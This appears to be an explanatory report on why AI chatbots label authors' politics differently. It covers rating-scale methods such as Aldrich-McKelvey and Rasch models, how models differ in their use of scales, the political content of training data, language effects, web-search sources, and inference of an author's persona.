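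De Angelis's *How Voters Distort their Perceptions and Why this Matters* applied a Bayesian version of the method to European election surveys and found patterns in how people use scales. Right-wing voters shifted the scale, seeing parties as more progressive than they were, while knowledgeable voters stretched it, seeing larger differences between parties. The study covered only voters, but if chatbots behave similarly, one that knows little about a group of authors might place them close together near the middle.

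Voteview's *Ideological perceptions of the 2016 presidential candidates* (2016) applied the original method to a survey in which Americans placed themselves and politicians on a seven-point scale from "extremely liberal" to "extremely conservative". The corrected scores put Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton and the Democratic Party close together, with Clinton slightly nearer the centre.

Hare, Armstrong and colleagues (2015) developed the Bayesian version in *Using Bayesian Aldrich‐McKelvey Scaling to Study Citizens' Ideological Preferences and Perceptions*. It gives a range of plausible values, instead of a single best estimate, for each position and for each rater's shift and stretch. Swatton warns that shift and stretch have slightly different meanings in the Bayesian and original versions, so researchers shouldn't compare the numbers directly.

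According to *Hierarchical Bayesian Aldrich–McKelvey Scaling*, the 2015 version follows individual answers too closely and gives poor results for a considerable share of respondents. The newer version assumes that raters' shifts and stretches come from a common distribution, which pulls extreme estimates towards typical values when a rater has given few answers. It also allows a negative stretch, for people who read the scale backwards. A chatbot might also read the scale backwards if it were asked for a score from 0 to 10 without being told which end was left.

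A plain average may work just as well if the goal is only to recover the order. In Swatton's simulation of 500 respondents and six parties, simple averages tracked the true positions about as closely as the method's estimates. But averaging a handful of chatbots is riskier, especially if they skip different authors. In the example above, if only B rated the third author and only A rated the fourth, the two authors would score 0.8 and 0.75, and the order would be wrong.

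### Disagreements that rescaling can't remove

If two chatbots order authors differently, correcting for how each one shifts and stretches the scale won't make them agree. Either at least one has made an error, or they are judging different things. For example, one may be judging a columnist's views on guns and the other that columnist's views on abortion.

*The Model as One Rater Among Several* compares how nine models placed 80 Middle Eastern and North African parties on several axes from −10 to +10. Each model's average correlation with the others was between 0.85 and 0.90, and their scores differed by about two points on average. But in one extreme case, on an axis from anti-regime to pro-regime, the models split over Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian group that overthrew the Ba'athist government and took power. Five models scored it −9 or −10, and four scored it between +7 and +8. Their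 written reasons gave the same facts, but some models scored the group's attitude to the old regime and others scored its attitude to the new one. The average would be about −2, a nearly neutral score that no model gave.

Three language-model coders then classified the disagreement in the 22 most disputed cases on that axis, attributing 64% of it to interpretation, 18% to conflicting facts and 18% to confusion about the definition. These percentages are only a rough guide because the coders may share the blind spots of the models they judged.

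Definitions help when the meaning of an axis is merely unclear. Gemini and Grok first scored the parties with only the names of the two ends of each axis, then with full definitions. The average gap between their scores fell from 2.81 points to 2.50, and the correlation rose from 0.81 to 0.89. A uniform shift or stretch of the scores can't change a correlation, so the definitions must have changed what the models were scoring, at least in part. For example, one model first gave Israel's Likud party +4 for commitment to liberal democracy, apparently because Israel holds elections. It gave −3 once the definition made clear that the axis also covered how a party uses power.

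A single model can also give different ratings when it works from different evidence. In a small pilot, a researcher compared the scores one model gave parties based on cited documents with the scores it had given from memory. The correlation was only 0.65, and the average gap was 3.7 points, larger than the typical gap between two different models.

Rescaling also can't separate a zero that means "centrist" from one that means "no politics". The study avoided this problem by leaving a party's score blank on any axis that didn't apply to it.

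Shared mistakes are also a problem, because Aldrich and McKelvey's method assumes that errors are unrelated. If one misleading profile leads every chatbot to place a columnist too far right, the method's estimate of the columnist's position will also be too far right.

### Evidence that models use scales differently

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, 2026) show how much models can differ in their use of a rating scale. They compared Wikipedia's articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in government with those in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. Four models rated each article on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" the politician to "strongly biased in favor". These ratings measure neutrality rather than left–right position, so they are closer to favourability ratings than to placements on the political spectrum.

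DeepSeek called 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Claude called 25% neutral. Yet all four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia. The table shows the size of the bias from 0 (neutral) to 2 (strongly biased in either direction).

| Judge | Neutral, Grokipedia | Neutral, Wikipedia | Average bias, Grokipedia | Average bias, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% | 0.95 | 0.71 |
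| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Claude and DeepSeek could differ this much even if they gave every article the same underlying bias score. Suppose these scores followed a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with higher scores more favourable to the politician. DeepSeek's figures would fit a neutral range from about −1.5 to 1.5. Claude rated 19.8% of articles as biased against the politician and 55.1% as biased in favour, which would fit a neutral range from about −0.85 to −0.13. Claude's range would be much narrower and entirely below the average, so an article with an average score would count as favourable.

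Vlahos and colleagues conclude that Claude distinguishes strongly between Wikipedia and Grokipedia and that Grok distinguishes least. The conclusion about Claude depends on the measure. Claude has the largest gap in points, but it also uses more of the scale. In percentage terms, Claude scored Grokipedia 34% higher for bias than Wikipedia, while DeepSeek scored it 60% higher. Grok scored it 11% higher and had the smallest difference on both measures.

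Agreement about two encyclopedias is also a weak test of ordering, since there are only two possible orders. Four judges choosing at random would all pick the same encyclopedia one time in eight. On individual articles, all four gave the same rating 24% of the time and were within one point of each other 88% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.403. Like Cohen's kappa, it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but it can handle more than two raters. So the judges probably disagreed about some of the articles themselves, as well as about where neutrality ends.

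Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, measured scale use more directly, although their subject was hate speech. They had nine models answer ten questions about each of a set of social media comments, such as whether the comment was insulting or called for violence. They analysed the answers with a Rasch model, which treats a rater's choice between two neighbouring answers as the sum of separate influences:

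log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The left side is the log odds that the rater picks answer k instead of the next milder answer. θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how much hatefulness the question requires, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the threshold for answer k. Severity shifts the rater's whole scale, so a rater with high severity calls a comment hateful only at a higher level of hatefulness. The thresholds are the cut points between adjacent answers. The model has no term that stretches or compresses the scale for individual raters.

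All nine models had lower severity than the median human, so they flagged comments more readily. Models from the same company sometimes differed greatly in severity, which suggests that a company's next chatbot may differ from its last one too. Even so, a scale built only from the models' answers ranked the comments much like one built from human answers, with a rank correlation of 0.916.

However, a single shift per model didn't fully describe the differences. Compared with their usual severity, the models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily, and generally labelled comments as dehumanising or as calling for violence or genocide less readily. If political ratings work the same way, a chatbot might label columns about immigration right-wing on slight evidence but require much stronger evidence for columns about tax. A single correction for the chatbot would then be wrong for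 both subjects.

The order of the questions also mattered. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed it, most models became less likely to give a more hateful rating, though the change was statistically significant for only four. The largest change was for GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of moving up one step on the rating scale fell by a factor of 1.84, enough to turn a 50% chance into a 35% chance.

Small changes to the scale can also change political labels. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models rate the political leaning of 1,700 American news sentences on 16 scales. Each scale had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed decimals or only whole numbers, and either ran from negative to positive or had no negative numbers. The researchers converted every score to a range from 0 to 1 and divided that range into equal thirds for left, centre and right.

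Changing one feature of the scale, such as replacing −5 to +5 with 0 to 10, moved 13% to 15% of the sentences into a different category, though some of those changes may reflect random variation between answers. A detailed scoring guide didn't help, and for political leaning it made the labels slightly less stable. Definitions did help in the Middle Eastern study, but the two findings are compatible because definitions can bring two models closer on what an axis means without determining how either one turns a judgment into a number.

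The results from Jo and colleagues also mean that shift and stretch depend on both the chatbot and the question. Shift and stretch values estimated from scores between −10 and +10 may not explain the labels the same chatbot gives when asked only whether a writer is left or right.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by looking only at changes in a rating. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used three models to score chatbots' answers from −10 for extreme left to +10 for extreme right. It focuses on how scores changed when users revealed something about themselves, and assumes that each judge's bias stayed about the same. Subtracting one score from another removes a constant shift in a judge's ratings, but it doesn't correct for how widely the judge spreads them. In the earlier example, the gap between the second and third authors is 0.3 for A and 0.6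 for B.

The three judges ranked the original answers very similarly, with rank correlations of at least 0.91. The correlations were only 0.38 to 0.76 for the changes in score after a user stated both an identity and an opinion. These changes were probably small compared with the judges' errors. Differences in how widely the judges spread their scores can't explain the drop, because they don't affect ranks.

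### Asking for scores or comparisons

Asking a chatbot which of two authors is further right avoids the shift, the stretch and the cut points. Chatbots A and B both place the third author to the right of the second, whatever numbers they would have given. This is one reason researchers use the Bradley–Terry method to compare politicians and agencies.

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether comparisons give better results than scores. The study used three collections of American political texts that people had already compared in pairs: survey answers for fear about immigration, campaign advertisements for negativity, and statements by members of Congress for grandstanding. None of the comparisons was about left–right position.

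When the models scored texts directly, their scores bunched around a few numbers. On a scale from 1 to 9, Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Bunching loses information that a shift or stretch would preserve, because no later correction can separate two texts with the same score. Comparisons worked better than direct scores.

But scoring with a weighted average worked at least as well as comparisons. Before a model gives a number, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or number, and Licht and colleagues used those probabilities to calculate the average. If a model assigns 60% to a score of 6, 30% to 7 and 10% to 5, the average is 6.2. Another text might get 60% for 6 and 40% for 5, which averages 5.6. Both texts would have received a raw score of 6.

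With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 72B's weighted scores had rank correlations with the human scale of 0.87 for immigration fear, 0.92 for negativity and 0.66 for grandstanding. The correlations for its comparisons were 0.84, 0.87 and 0.56, in the same order. Weighting barely changed Llama 3.3 70B's scores, because that model put nearly all the probability on one number.

These results make comparisons less attractive for researchers who can see a model's probabilities. Scoring 100 authors takes 100 questions, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. Researchers can reduce that number by comparing only a sample of the pairs. Ordinary users see only the final answer, and companies often restrict access to the probabilities. When Licht and colleagues tried GPT-4o, the probability of at least one possible score was typically missing for more than 90% of the texts. Asking the same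 question many times and averaging the scores would be a rough substitute for using the probabilities.

The way researchers record an answer can also create disagreement. Attia and Chudziak checked whether the party that a model placed highest on an issue was the one it named in a direct comparison. The two matched 86.2% of the time when the comparison ended with a fixed line naming the party, and 58.0% when software had to find the party in ordinary prose. In about a quarter of the responses, the software recorded the same party as placing both the most and the least emphasis on the issue, which is impossible.

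## What the chatbot has read about the author

Two chatbots that use the scale the same way can label the columnist differently if they learned from different texts. The difference in texts matters most when a chatbot has only the columnist's name and can't search the web, because its answer then mostly reflects the columnist's reputation. The training data may include the columnist's own work, but columnists rarely label their own politics, so the labels come mainly from other people's writing, such as news reports, reviews, forum arguments and perhaps an encyclopedia entry.

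### Labels from a name alone

News outlets offer a way to test this. Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, gave five older models only an outlet's web address and asked whether the outlet was left, centre or right. Llama 3 70B matched Media Bias/Fact Check's label 87.4% of the time, and GPT-3.5 matched it 63.6% of the time. Always answering "centre" would have matched the label 42.7% of the time.

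The researchers then gave the models the address together with summaries of five recent articles, one at a time, and took the most common answer. Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell to 75.0%, and two smaller models fell from about 87% to 32% and 42%. Only GPT-3.5 improved, to 73.0%. The second test seems to have covered fewer outlets, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but most of the models did better when they relied on the outlet's reputation alone than when they also had article summaries. They may have learned the ratings themselves, because Media Bias/Fact Check publishes them on the open web.

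When the researchers added "left-center" and "right-center" to the options, no model working from the address alone got more than 51.0% right. The models identified which side an outlet was on much more accurately than how far to that side it was. When one chatbot calls an author "centrist" and another says "right-leaning", they differ on this finer distinction.

Reputation also helps only when the author or outlet has one. Mujahid and colleagues got their best results from a separate classifier trained on GPT-3.5's answers to detailed questions about each outlet. The classifier's errors clustered among less popular outlets, and it did better on American outlets than on others.

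### How one author gets two reputations

Suppose one chatbot's training data includes 1,000 documents that label the columnist, 550 as "right-leaning" and 450 as "centrist", and another chatbot's training data has the opposite split. If each chatbot gives the more common label, the two will always disagree, even though each label's share differs by only ten percentage points between the two sets of data. Real models don't count labels like this, but the example shows how a small difference in the mix of texts could produce a different one-word answer.

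The mix of writing about the columnist could differ because the companies collected text from different outlets. Gun-control campaigners and liberal magazines may describe the columnist as right-wing, while free-market magazines may praise the same columnist as an independent thinker. If a company's data contains more of the critics' writing, its model will associate the columnist mainly with defending guns.

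Some developers deliberately change the mix of training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered out Russian state propaganda. They blocked known disinformation sites and filtered Russian-language text by topic, arguing that Russian law suppresses alternative views on subjects such as LGBT rights. A Russian dissident writer could have a very different reputation in the remaining text than in the unfiltered text.

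A chatbot's label for an author can also be out of date. Suppose the columnist opposed abortion rights for fifteen years and changed their mind in early 2026. A model whose training data ends in 2025 has been trained only on the earlier views, and will probably call the columnist a conservative. A model with a later cutoff could still give the old label if 900 of its training documents describe the old views and 100 describe the new ones, though it might mention the change if asked about abortion specifically.

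### The politics of open training data

Most companies don't publish their training data, but a few developers do. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) covers OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open models whose datasets do not overlap. The researchers sampled roughly 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each dataset and used two language models to sort them into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. More than 90% were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset.

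The researchers then compared the documents' stances with the models' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. They had each model respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, 2,160 times per statement in varied wordings, and scored its stance on each issue from −1 (consistent opposition) to 1 (consistent support). Another language model counted how many documents supported a policy (S) and how many opposed it (O), and the researchers calculated the documents' stance as (S − O) / (S + O).

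| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main text-prediction stage | 3.84% | 2.17% | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, later text-prediction stage | 3.06% | 1.85% | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, text prediction | 3.13% | 1.38% | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, text prediction | 4.46% | 1.75% | 0.66 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 0.96 |
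| DPO mix | OLMo 3, training on preferences | 1.88% | 0.42% | 0.93 |

The average correlation was high, at 0.88, but each correlation was based on only eight issues. For Falcon 2, the plausible range ran from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's result was not statistically significant because the model gave many invalid answers.

A bigger problem with reading the correlations as cause and effect is that the stances in the datasets for the text-prediction stages were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. Falcon 2's stances would therefore probably have matched OLMo 3's training data about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say the results don't show that changing the data would change the model. The document counts may also understate the imbalance, because when the sorting models were tested on news articles that people had labelled, they found 75% of the right-leaning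 articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

We can't infer what a model has learned about one columnist from an overall surplus of left-leaning text. Left-leaning writers might call the columnist right-wing because of their views on guns, while right-leaning writers might call the same person a liberal because of their views on abortion. The similarity between the datasets may be more informative, because if large web collections have much the same politics, chatbots trained on them should learn similar reputations for famous people. If only a few dozen documents discuss an author, one hostile profile included by chance could matter much more.

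A more direct approach, at least for models with open training data, would be to search that data for the author's name. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) searched training data for documents that mentioned terms from 32 US Supreme Court cases, on topics such as abortion and voting rights. The models' leanings strongly reflected those in the documents but had no strong correlation with public opinion in surveys.

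### Changing what a model has read

The best evidence that training texts change a model's descriptions comes from an experiment on Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an open model, Llama 2 13B, extra training on three sets of Chinese documents: news articles that the government had scripted, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and from similar dates, and a random sample of other Chinese web text. The researchers then asked the model about China's leaders and institutions.

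All three sets made the answers more favourable to the government, and the scripted articles had the strongest effect. After training on only 6,400 of them, the model gave a more favourable answer in Chinese than the original model almost 80% of the time. The original model called China an autocratic country, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it called China a democracy.

The researchers changed the training data themselves, so the result is evidence of causation rather than just correlation. But they added the articles at the end of training, to a small model that had been trained on little Chinese text. The same articles might have less effect on a large commercial model trained on them along with billions of other documents.

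Such articles are common in real training data. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public training dataset, and found that 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with state-coordinated media. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular leaders or political institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so much of the text had spread through copying. A profile of a columnist could spread in the same way, although developers usually try to remove duplicates from training data.

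State media can make up even more of the available text in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media accounts for up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

### How 19 models describe the same people

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared how models from different countries describe the same people. They selected 3,991 politically relevant people from Pantheon, a database of historical figures drawn from Wikipedia. They excluded anyone who was born before 1850, died before 1920, or lacked a Wikipedia summary in one or more of the six official UN languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. More than half were politicians or military figures, but the list also included writers, journalists, philosophers and economists.

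The researchers first asked each of 19 models to "tell me about" a person, such as Edward Snowden, without mentioning politics or ratings. They then opened a new conversation, showed the same model its own description as something "someone wrote", and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to choose from five answers, from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude rated its own description of Snowden as neutral. The researchers repeated this for every person in each of the six languages that a model supported, and checked the descriptions against Wikipedia to make sure the model had the right person.

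The researchers used this indirect method because models often answer direct questions about their opinions inconsistently. To compare the results, they gave each person tags for the causes that person supported or opposed, such as environmentalism or the European Union, using 61 tags in total. They then averaged the ratings for each tag and adjusted them for how positive each group of models or language was overall, so the differences below are relative.

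The language of the question made a clear difference:

- In Arabic, the models were relatively favourable to advocates of free markets.
- In Chinese, they were favourable to supporters of China and supply-side economics, and very negative about China's critics.
- In English, French and Spanish, the results were similar to each other. The models favoured people associated with human rights, equality, multiculturalism and environmentalism, with English usually the closest of the three to the overall average.
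- In Russian, they favoured people who were critical of the West.

How favourably a model described people also varied with its maker's region. Western models were favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, and more critical of people associated with Marxism and nationalisation. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest and were more negative about human rights and equality advocates. Chinese models were particularly critical of China's opponents, and Russian models favoured supporters of nationalisation.

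The gap was larger when region and language changed together. American models answering in English treated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favorably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models treated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favorably, with some exceptions.

Models from the same country also differed. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people with progressive values, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people who stood for national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model was more favourable to those associated with central planning.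 These models date from 2024 or earlier, so these differences may not apply to current versions.

Buyl and colleagues measured favourability, not political placement. The same texts might affect both, though the study didn't test this. If an author's admirers tend to write "independent" and critics tend to write "right-wing", a model that has learned mostly from the critics might describe the author more coldly and place them further to the right.

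Their title also suggests more about the cause than the results can show. A difference between Gemini and Grok in English might come from their training texts, their alignment tuning or both. The researchers say they did not try to identify causes because most companies disclose too little about how they build their models. Each region's average also covers whichever languages its models supported, so some of the difference between regions may be a difference between languages.

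Each model also rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from how the models use the rating scale. The adjustment for overall positivity corrects for only part of that.

### Asking in another language

Comparing one model's answers in different languages is more informative than comparing different companies' models, because the weights are the same. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and English. The answers were translated into a single language, and nine research assistants compared them in pairs without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance.

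The researchers found a similar pattern in 37 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. Models were more favourable to a government in its own country's language when that country had less media freedom. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a model draws more on Chinese texts when it answers in Chinese. Tuning could also contribute, because companies may do more of it in English.

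A model's own lean also changes with language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the October 2026 study of five models' Political Compass scores, found that the shift has no consistent direction. On the economic axis, GPT-3.5's score went from −5.7 in English to −0.9 in French, while GPT-5.2's went from −5.7 to −7.4. Qwen 2.5's barely changed. Four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order when the questions were in Spanish or French instead of English. Some of these reversals mean little, because the models had almost the same score in English.

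To check whether poor translation caused the differences, the researchers ran the test again with new machine translations. Of the 13 most robust differences between languages in the original test, 12 held up. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models in 14 languages and found significant differences between languages in every model. However, as *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* acknowledges, Weeber and colleagues found very few differences across five Western European languages when they used statements from voting-advice websites.

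None of these tests required models to place other people. A Spanish question about the American columnist could still produce a different label from an English one. The model may have been trained on only a few Spanish texts about the columnist, perhaps all about American gun laws. "Centrist" may also suggest different views in Spanish political writing.

### When the chatbot searches the web

Web search changes the evidence a chatbot uses to place an author. The chatbot sends a query to a search engine, receives text from some of the resulting pages, and uses that text to write its answer. If a retrieved page calls the author "a conservative columnist", the chatbot may repeat the phrase. The answer still reflects the author's reputation, but it now depends more on a few pages found that day than on everything in the training data. The model's weights still affect what the chatbot searches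 for, how it reads the pages, and how it chooses between conflicting descriptions.

Different chatbots cite different pages. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from 12 models by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, collected from real conversations between March and May 2025. About 9% went to news outlets. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most often, Google's the *Times of India* group's website, and Perplexity's the BBC. Pairs of models from the same company scored 0.82 to 0.99 for similarity in the news outlets they cited, where 1 means the same outlets in the same proportions. Pairs from different companies scored 0.11 to 0.58.

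All three companies' models nevertheless cited mostly left-leaning news outlets, judged by whether Democrats or Republicans shared each outlet's links on Twitter. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) also found that GPT models with web search tended to cite left-leaning sources with high reliability ratings. A left-leaning newspaper might be more likely to call the columnist right-wing, but neither study tested whether chatbots label people differently depending on their sources.

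Business arrangements can also affect which sources a chatbot uses. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a centre-left British think tank, tested four AI tools on news questions. According to the institute's *Revealed*, ChatGPT used the *Guardian* in 58% of its answers, the *Telegraph* in 4% and the *Daily Mail* in none. Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini cited the BBC, which the institute attributes partly to unclear rules about how AI companies may use news content. If ChatGPT looked up a British columnist in the same way, it would be far more likely to find the *Guardian*'s description than the *Telegraph*'s.

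If an author has an encyclopedia entry, it may matter more than any newspaper. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that Wikipedia made up 41% of Gemini's citations. Gemini and Grok drew on the smallest range of websites, so a single page could strongly affect their answers. But citations don't show every source a chatbot uses, since it can use a page without citing it, and Gemini models rarely gave links in the fact-checking study.

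xAI's Grokipedia is a much smaller source. Everything-PR News (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia: Which Matters More for Brands?*, reports a count by the search-analytics company Ahrefs of 24.9 million AI citations for Wikipedia and 356,200 for Grokipedia, a ratio of about 70 to 1. An earlier Ahrefs count, in techyes' *Ai chatbots citing grokipedia*, found Grokipedia in about 8,600 Gemini answers out of 9.5 million, or 0.09%.

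Chatbots seem to cite Grokipedia mostly for obscure or very specific questions, such as those about a minor columnist. The *Guardian* found that GPT-5.2 cited it nine times in answers to just over a dozen questions, some of them about the life of the historian Richard Evans, according to Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. The choice of encyclopedia could affect the tone of an answer, since all four models in the audit by Vlahos and colleagues rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. It could also affect the facts in the answer. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalist Adair (2026) reported many errors in Grokipedia's articles about his own life and work, but credited it with finding details from obscure parts of the internet.

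Search can get around a model's training cutoff only if the pages it finds are up to date. In *Grokipedia stories*, Masnick and Moody quote an investigation by the website Lawfare that found Grokipedia had largely stopped accepting updates in April 2026. Weeks after SpaceX's stock market launch in June, Grokipedia's page on the company still didn't mention it. Монахова reports in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* that updates had resumed by September. If the columnist had changed their mind about abortion in May, a chatbot that relied on Grokipedia that summer would probably have described their old views, even with web search turned on.

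## How a chatbot infers an author's politics from a text or a name

If a reader pastes in an unsigned essay by an obscure blogger, a chatbot can label the author's politics without a name to search for or a reputation to repeat. It bases the label partly on the views in the essay. It can also use persona inference, the model's guess about what kind of person wrote the text, which can lead it to attribute political views to the author that the essay never mentions.

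### Why predicting text rewards guessing the author

Models learn by predicting how texts continue, and different people continue the same text differently. Suppose a columnist writes an essay that names no party and argues that cities should allow apartment buildings on land now reserved for single-family houses. One sentence begins "The people hurt most by these rules are". A free-market economist might continue with "owners", who can't build apartments on their own land, while a progressive housing campaigner might continue with "renters".

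Say that 60% of free-market writers and 10% of campaigners would write "owners". A model that can't tell the two groups apart should give "owners" a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35%. If the earlier paragraphs make a free-market writer 80% likely, the probability rises to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50%. In general, with g standing for the group the writer belongs to:

P(next word | text) = Σ_g P(g | text) × P(next word | g, text)

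Weights that respond to signs of who is writing make better predictions, so training tends to favour them, although no programmer asks for this.

### From zoning to a political label

A chatbot could guess the columnist's politics in four steps. The first is to identify the topic, which reveals little here because both free-market economists and progressive campaigners want looser zoning. The second is to look at vocabulary. The columnist writes "property rights" and "red tape" but never "housing justice". The third step is to link these words to a group, free-market writers, and the fourth is to link that group to a set of political views.

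Suppose the columnist's phrases are four times as common in essays by free-market writers as in essays by campaigners. If the two groups were equally likely to begin with, the odds are 4 to 1 that the columnist is a free-market writer, which is a probability of 80%. Suppose also that other people call 75% of the free-market writers right-leaning, but only 10% of the campaigners. The chance that other people would call the columnist right-leaning is then 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 62%.

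A second chatbot may have learned from texts in which campaigners also complain about red tape, so that the same phrases are only 1.5 times as common among free-market writers as among campaigners. The odds that the columnist is a free-market writer are then 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%, and the chance that the columnist is right-leaning is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 49%. If both chatbots answer "right-leaning" only when the chance is above half, they will disagree about the essay even though they understood it equally well.

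The numbers are invented, and a model doesn't work through these steps one by one. Each step is still reasonable, but the result can easily be wrong about this author. Nothing in the essay suggests that its author defends abortion rights, and a guess about the group can't establish that they do.

### Guessing politics from ordinary conversation

Models can guess an author's politics from text that isn't about politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B whether the writers of online posts were closer to the Republicans or the Democrats. Both models date from 2024, so current chatbots may well do better.

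The posts came from Debate.org, where 3,511 users had stated their party, and Reddit, where users don't state theirs. For Reddit, the researchers picked about 1,000 people whose comments other users liked in a conservative forum and about 1,000 from a Democratic one. They used only what these people had written outside those two forums.

Lee and colleagues report macro F1 scores. For each party, F1 combines precision (P), the share of texts given that party's label that deserved it, with recall (R), the share of that party's texts that received the label:

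F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average for the two parties. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here, and a perfect rater would score 1.

The models inferred an author's politics from a single text only a little better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, and Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. Each Reddit text combined everything a user had recently written in one forum.

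Combining a person's texts worked much better. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and the best method was usually a majority vote among the answers with the highest confidence. GPT-4o then scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit, using only texts on general topics. The gain may have been larger on Reddit simply because there were about 23 texts per user, compared with about 6 on Debate.org. If a model were right about 60% of single texts and its errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 68% of the time with five texts and 84% with 23.

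Accuracy also depended on the topic. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.750 on people's political posts and 0.742 on their posts about religion. Posts about science and health also contained useful clues, with scores of 0.698 and 0.687, while posts about sports, music, fashion and films contained fewer. Much the same topics were easy or hard for both models.

Some of the revealing words were openly political, such as "tax" and "abortion". Others were cultural. GPT-4o was more confident when a text about cars mentioned "Tesla" or one about music mentioned "Taylor Swift". Democrats and Republicans used some of the most revealing terms, such as "minimum wage", about equally often, so the model's guesses must also have depended on how people used these terms, not just how often.

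These results probably overstate how well a model could place the columnist. Everyone in the study had publicly signalled a side, and "Republican" and "Democratic" were the only possible answers. A model could do well on this test and still be unable to identify centrists.

### What a model holds but doesn't report

A model's answer can also fail to reflect the political information inside the model. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) gave 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to Llama 3.1 8B, one at a time and without names, and asked for the author's party. The model was right 64.4% of the time.

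Tam then looked inside the model. As Llama processes a text, each of its 32 layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small separate program trained on examples with known answers to predict something from those numbers. Tam's probe multiplied each number by a weight and added the results, so that a higher total predicted a more Republican tweet.

Tam measured the probe's success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Some of the probes in the first few layers did little better than chance, but by layer 14 the AUC had passed 0.92. At layer 18 it was 0.945, or 0.935 on a stricter test with tweets that the probe hadn't learned from.

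AUC measures how well a rater orders authors, while accuracy measures how often it labels them correctly. Suppose a rater gives every Democratic tweet a 0.3 and every Republican tweet a 0.4, and calls a tweet Republican only above 0.5. The order is perfect, so the AUC is 1, but the rater calls every tweet Democratic and gets all the Republican ones wrong.

Tam also attributes the gap to the many tweets that carry no partisan signal, such as the "Happy Festivus" that Senator Rand Paul tweets every December. These tweets can't explain the whole gap, because they lower an AUC as well. The two parties' average scores on the probe were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If each party's scores followed a bell curve of the same width, a well-placed cutoff would sort about 83% of the tweets correctly. Much of the gap must therefore come from the step between Llama's hidden states and its answer, or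 from the probe's advantage of training on tweets with known authors.

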